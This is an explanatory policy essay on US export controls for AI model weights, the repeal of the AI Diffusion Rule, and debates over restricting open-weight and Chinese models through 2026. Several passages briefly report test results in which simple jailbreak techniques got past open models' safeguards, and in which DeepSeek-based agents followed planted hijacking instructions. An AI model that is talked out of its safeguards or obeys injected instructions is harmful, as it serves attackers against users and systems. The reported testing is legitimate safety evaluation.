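BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Commerce Department, which wanted to keep the United States ahead in AI, had called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said they would have badly hurt industry and American interests. American companies and allied governments had also protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). These complaints were about the rule as a whole, and the exemption for published weights does not seem to have prompted them.

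The announcement did not repeal the rule. One version of the press release said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, and another said that it had "initiated" one. When GAO asked, Commerce confirmed that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that the rule remained legally in effect, and that the promise not to enforce it was also a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress first. For about eighteen months, then, a company that exported controlled weights without a licence would have been breaking a rule that the government had promised not to enforce.

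BIS sent the White House a final rule on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An earlier official summary had said that BIS would rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and issue a simpler framework for exporting American AI.

BIS formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, the repeal removed ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights, along with most of the rest of the rule. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made advanced chips, but it did not replace the control on weights.

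BIS instead added controls on computing power. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an arms embargo. They also generally need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are too likely to pass them on. These measures make it harder for Chinese companies to train and run large models, but they don't stop anyone from exporting finished weights.

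In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a letter to Anthropic to control closed models. The letter covered access through apps and programming interfaces, as well as foreign employees of American companies. The AI Diffusion Rule had restricted neither, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the letter an unprecedented use of export control law.

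The letter was also hard to reconcile with BIS's past opinions. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), points out that BIS has long treated offering software for download abroad as an export. But BIS did not count letting foreigners use software on an American server as an export, as long as they could not download it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later withdrew all of the letter's controls after BIS reassessed the risk of diversion. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that the two models no longer needed a licence.

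As of December 2026, the EAR have no classification for the weights of advanced models. BIS can still restrict a particular company's closed model by letter, or block exports to particular users and uses. A developer that publishes its weights without restrictions on sharing needs no licence, and would have needed none under the AI Diffusion Rule.

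## Whether open-weight models should face national-security restrictions

American law does not stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, however capable the model is. Some people want the government to block the most capable releases, or at least keep them out of China. The White House and much of the technology industry want more American open models. Others would let developers publish most models but have the government test the most capable ones first and block any that are too dangerous.

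### The case for restriction

People who want restrictions worry mostly about foreign armies and hackers, and there is now some evidence that both use open weights.

In November 2024, three months after NTIA's report, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used Meta's Llama 13B to build ChatBIT, a military chatbot for gathering and processing intelligence. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. Meta's terms forbade military use, but Meta had no real way to enforce them against the Chinese army. Meta replied that one outdated model hardly mattered when China was spending so much on AI.

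People linked to the Chinese army did use American weights, but the army probably didn't gain much. The researchers fine-tuned the model on only about 100,000 military dialogue records and did not say whether the army had put ChatBIT into service. Today they could start from a much better Chinese model.

The evidence on hacking is more recent. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. American export controls could not have prevented this, since neither the tool nor the model was American.

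Safeguards don't help much once a model's weights are public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Zhipu. But the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, makes the same general point, writing that users who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

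Congress has considered two bills that could have restricted exports of open weights, but has passed neither. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced the ENFORCE Act in the House in May 2024 with members of both parties. It would have given BIS explicit authority to require licences to export AI systems that threaten national security, and to require them of Americans who help foreigners build such systems. The bill itself would not have restricted any model, but supporters of open models feared that BIS would use the new power against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3. The full House never voted on it, and it expired in January 2025.

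A bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, goes much further. He introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed Washington with its R1 model. The bill would ban Americans from exporting AI technology to China, importing it from China, or doing AI research with Chinese companies and universities. It is not limited to the most capable models. Posting weights on a public website might count as exporting them, because someone in China can always obtain them. The bill appears to have gone no further than the Senate Judiciary Committee.

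An essay in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that export controls would end open access by forcing developers to check who was downloading a model. It adds that the controls would do little to prevent misuse inside the United States. A supporter of restrictions could accept the first point, because the aim is to end open access to models that are dangerous enough. The second point supports a stricter rule that also covers Americans, though such a rule would raise First Amendment problems.

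### The case for promoting American open models

In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House wrote that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. It left each developer to decide whether to release its models openly, but wanted the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and assigned NTIA to help small businesses adopt open models. The plan also called for stricter enforcement of the chip export controls.

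The best argument for this policy is that most countries and companies will use an open model, whoever makes it. Few governments, universities or start-ups can afford to train a leading model, and many don't want to depend on an expensive closed one. A second Just Security essay, from August 2026, argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push these users towards Chinese models. NTIA made a similar prediction in 2024. By 2026 American companies were themselves choosing Chinese models, and the House committees found that no American open model could match them on price and performance.

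Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, has argued that open weights discourage investment in better models, because developers struggle to earn back the cost of training if customers can download something nearly as good for free. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Both sides have money at stake. OpenAI sells access to closed models. Nvidia and Microsoft sell the chips and computing power that open models run on, and both signed an industry letter against broad restrictions, along with Meta and more than 230 others.

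A different problem, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel), is that governments have promoted open models without dealing with most of the risks. The White House seems to have gone further in August 2026, when it reportedly exempted American open-weight models from a voluntary federal review of the most advanced new models (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). This is backwards from a safety point of view, because the developer of a closed model, unlike that of an open one, can still fix it or switch it off if reviewers find a problem after its release.

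The Commerce Department does not appear to have restricted open weights in the second half of 2026. BIS's November rule covered chips and rented computing power. When BIS (2026) announced the rule, it said the United States was committed to promoting American technology around the world, and it did not mention open weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if BIS applies them at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious chokepoint, since people need it to run a downloaded model at scale.

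### The case for testing first

NTIA's plan to monitor for danger and keep the option of restriction was an early version of this position. More recent supporters want to make testing compulsory. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would require safety tests for every model, whatever its origin. An August 2026 essay in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues that the law should require developers of both open and closed models to reduce risks to acceptable levels. The Just Security essay on export controls also favours a model-by-model approach.

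This is an attractive compromise because most open models are harmless and a few may not be. A blanket rule would either restrict the harmless models or allow any harmful ones. But it is hard to decide which test results should stop a release. Testers can measure how often a model builds a working cyberattack, but somebody still has to choose the score that is too high, and a developer who has spent heavily on training will dispute it. The tests would also have to cover the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them.

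In August 2026, Z.ai said it would voluntarily hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai worked with vetted security partners and then published the weights under a permissive licence.

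Two weeks is little time to fix vulnerable software around the world. Anthropic had first given its closed model Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A delay can therefore help even if everyone expects attackers to get a similar model eventually. But the U.S. government could not have ordered Z.ai to wait longer, and a compulsory American test would bind only developers subject to American law.

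### How far open models trail closed ones

All three positions depend partly on how good open models are. Many of the best ones are now Chinese, so estimates of the gap between open and closed models are often also estimates of the gap between China and the United States.

In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Government testers have usually found longer gaps. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. This implies a lag of six months overall and four months in hacking.

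UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also tested GLM-5.2 and estimated that it was four to seven months behind in hacking. The institute had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Mozilla estimated in 2026 that Chinese open models were about four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

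A few months can make a big difference in ability. In July 2026, the British and American governments' institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop a complete attack from a given software vulnerability. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but scored only 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

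GLM-5.3 came out weeks later. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, and Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In tests by the security firm Irregular, however, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

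These estimates suggest that what NTIA called the policymaking runway is probably between three and eight months, which is less time than BIS usually needs to write a rule.

### What Chinese models do to the case for export limits

As NTIA pointed out in 2024, restricting American weights achieves little if other countries publish similar models. Chinese companies now publish strong models that anyone can easily download, including criminals in third countries and the Chinese army.

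But this argument applies only to models no more capable than the best one people can already download. If an American company had published a model in July 2026 that scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, hackers would have gained little, because they could already get Kimi K3. Kimi K3's availability is therefore a good reason to allow such a release. Hackers would have gained a great deal from a model that scored 76 per cent, and Kimi K3's availability has almost no bearing on whether to allow that.

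Chinese progress limits how long a restriction can work. A ban on releasing the stronger model might have gained several months. Whether that delay justifies the ban's drawbacks depends on how people use the time, for example whether software companies fix the flaws that the stronger model finds. An essay in Lawfare, a national security journal, rejects the idea that denying models to rivals keeps the United States ahead. Even so, a government could reasonably want a few months to patch the software in banks and power grids, regardless of which country is ahead.

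How Chinese developers caught up also matters. The House committees concluded that much of the developers' apparent progress came from American models. They said major Chinese developers had used fake accounts and proxy networks to collect the models' answers, which they could then train on, a practice called distillation. If the committees are right, keeping American weights secret is not enough to keep American capabilities from China, because distillation needs only access to the model. In that case, Chinese developers might also fall further behind if American companies got better at stopping distillation.

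China may not keep publishing its best models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks the most powerful ones are unlikely to remain free to download. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is less sure. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness but also for security and control, and Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance them. If China stopped, a powerful American open model might again give foreigners something they could not get elsewhere, which would strengthen the case for restricting it.

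### Restricting American use of Chinese weights

In 2024 officials worried mainly that American weights would go to China. By late 2026 many in Washington were more concerned about Chinese models entering the United States. Some officials suggested controls on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to a September essay in Lawfare.

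On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They found that American companies were adopting Chinese open models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, where Chinese models help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations.

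The chairs compared Chinese open-weight models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress's first warnings, and Congress later paid $5 billion to replace it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the chairs recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American alternatives.

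The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that has downloaded weights can keep running them even if the Chinese developer goes bankrupt or Beijing orders it to stop. The committees also accepted that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk that user data will be sent to China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, which is inconvenient but much easier than replacing a national telephone network. The company would lose access to future versions, though, and old models lose value quickly.

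There is better evidence that some Chinese models are less secure. CAISI (2025) found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. That model also complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. But GLM-5.2 appeared more robust than other Chinese open models in CAISI's 2026 tests. MacCarthy's proposal to test every model would distinguish between models that a ban based on nationality would treat alike.

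Export controls are the wrong tool for keeping Chinese models out. Zhipu is on BIS's Entity List, so American companies generally need a licence to send it items covered by the EAR. An American company can still download GLM-5.3, because the weights are coming in and not going out. The government would need a different kind of rule:

| Kind of rule | Who must obey it | Does it work on published weights? | Earlier example |
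|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Anyone sending controlled items abroad | Rarely, because foreigners can download them | The AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted them |
| Procurement rule | Federal agencies and their contractors | Yes, if contractors know which models they use | The 2018 ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment |
| Import or transaction ban | American companies and users | Partly, because downloads are hard to police | The 2024 ban on Kaspersky antivirus software |

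A procurement rule is the easiest restriction to defend. It governs what the government buys, so it can work even if everyone else has the weights. Developers can still publish their models, so the rule raises much weaker free-speech objections than a ban on release would.

Enforcing it would be harder. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so there may be no invoice to check. Anyone can also adapt a Chinese model, rename it and build it into another product, and a contractor who buys that product may not know where the model came from.

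A general import ban would have the same problem on a much larger scale, and it would also face a legal problem. Commerce banned Kaspersky's software under powers that rest on the sanctions statute, which bars the government from controlling "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that limit when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. If weights count as informational materials, the government might need a new law to keep Americans from downloading them.
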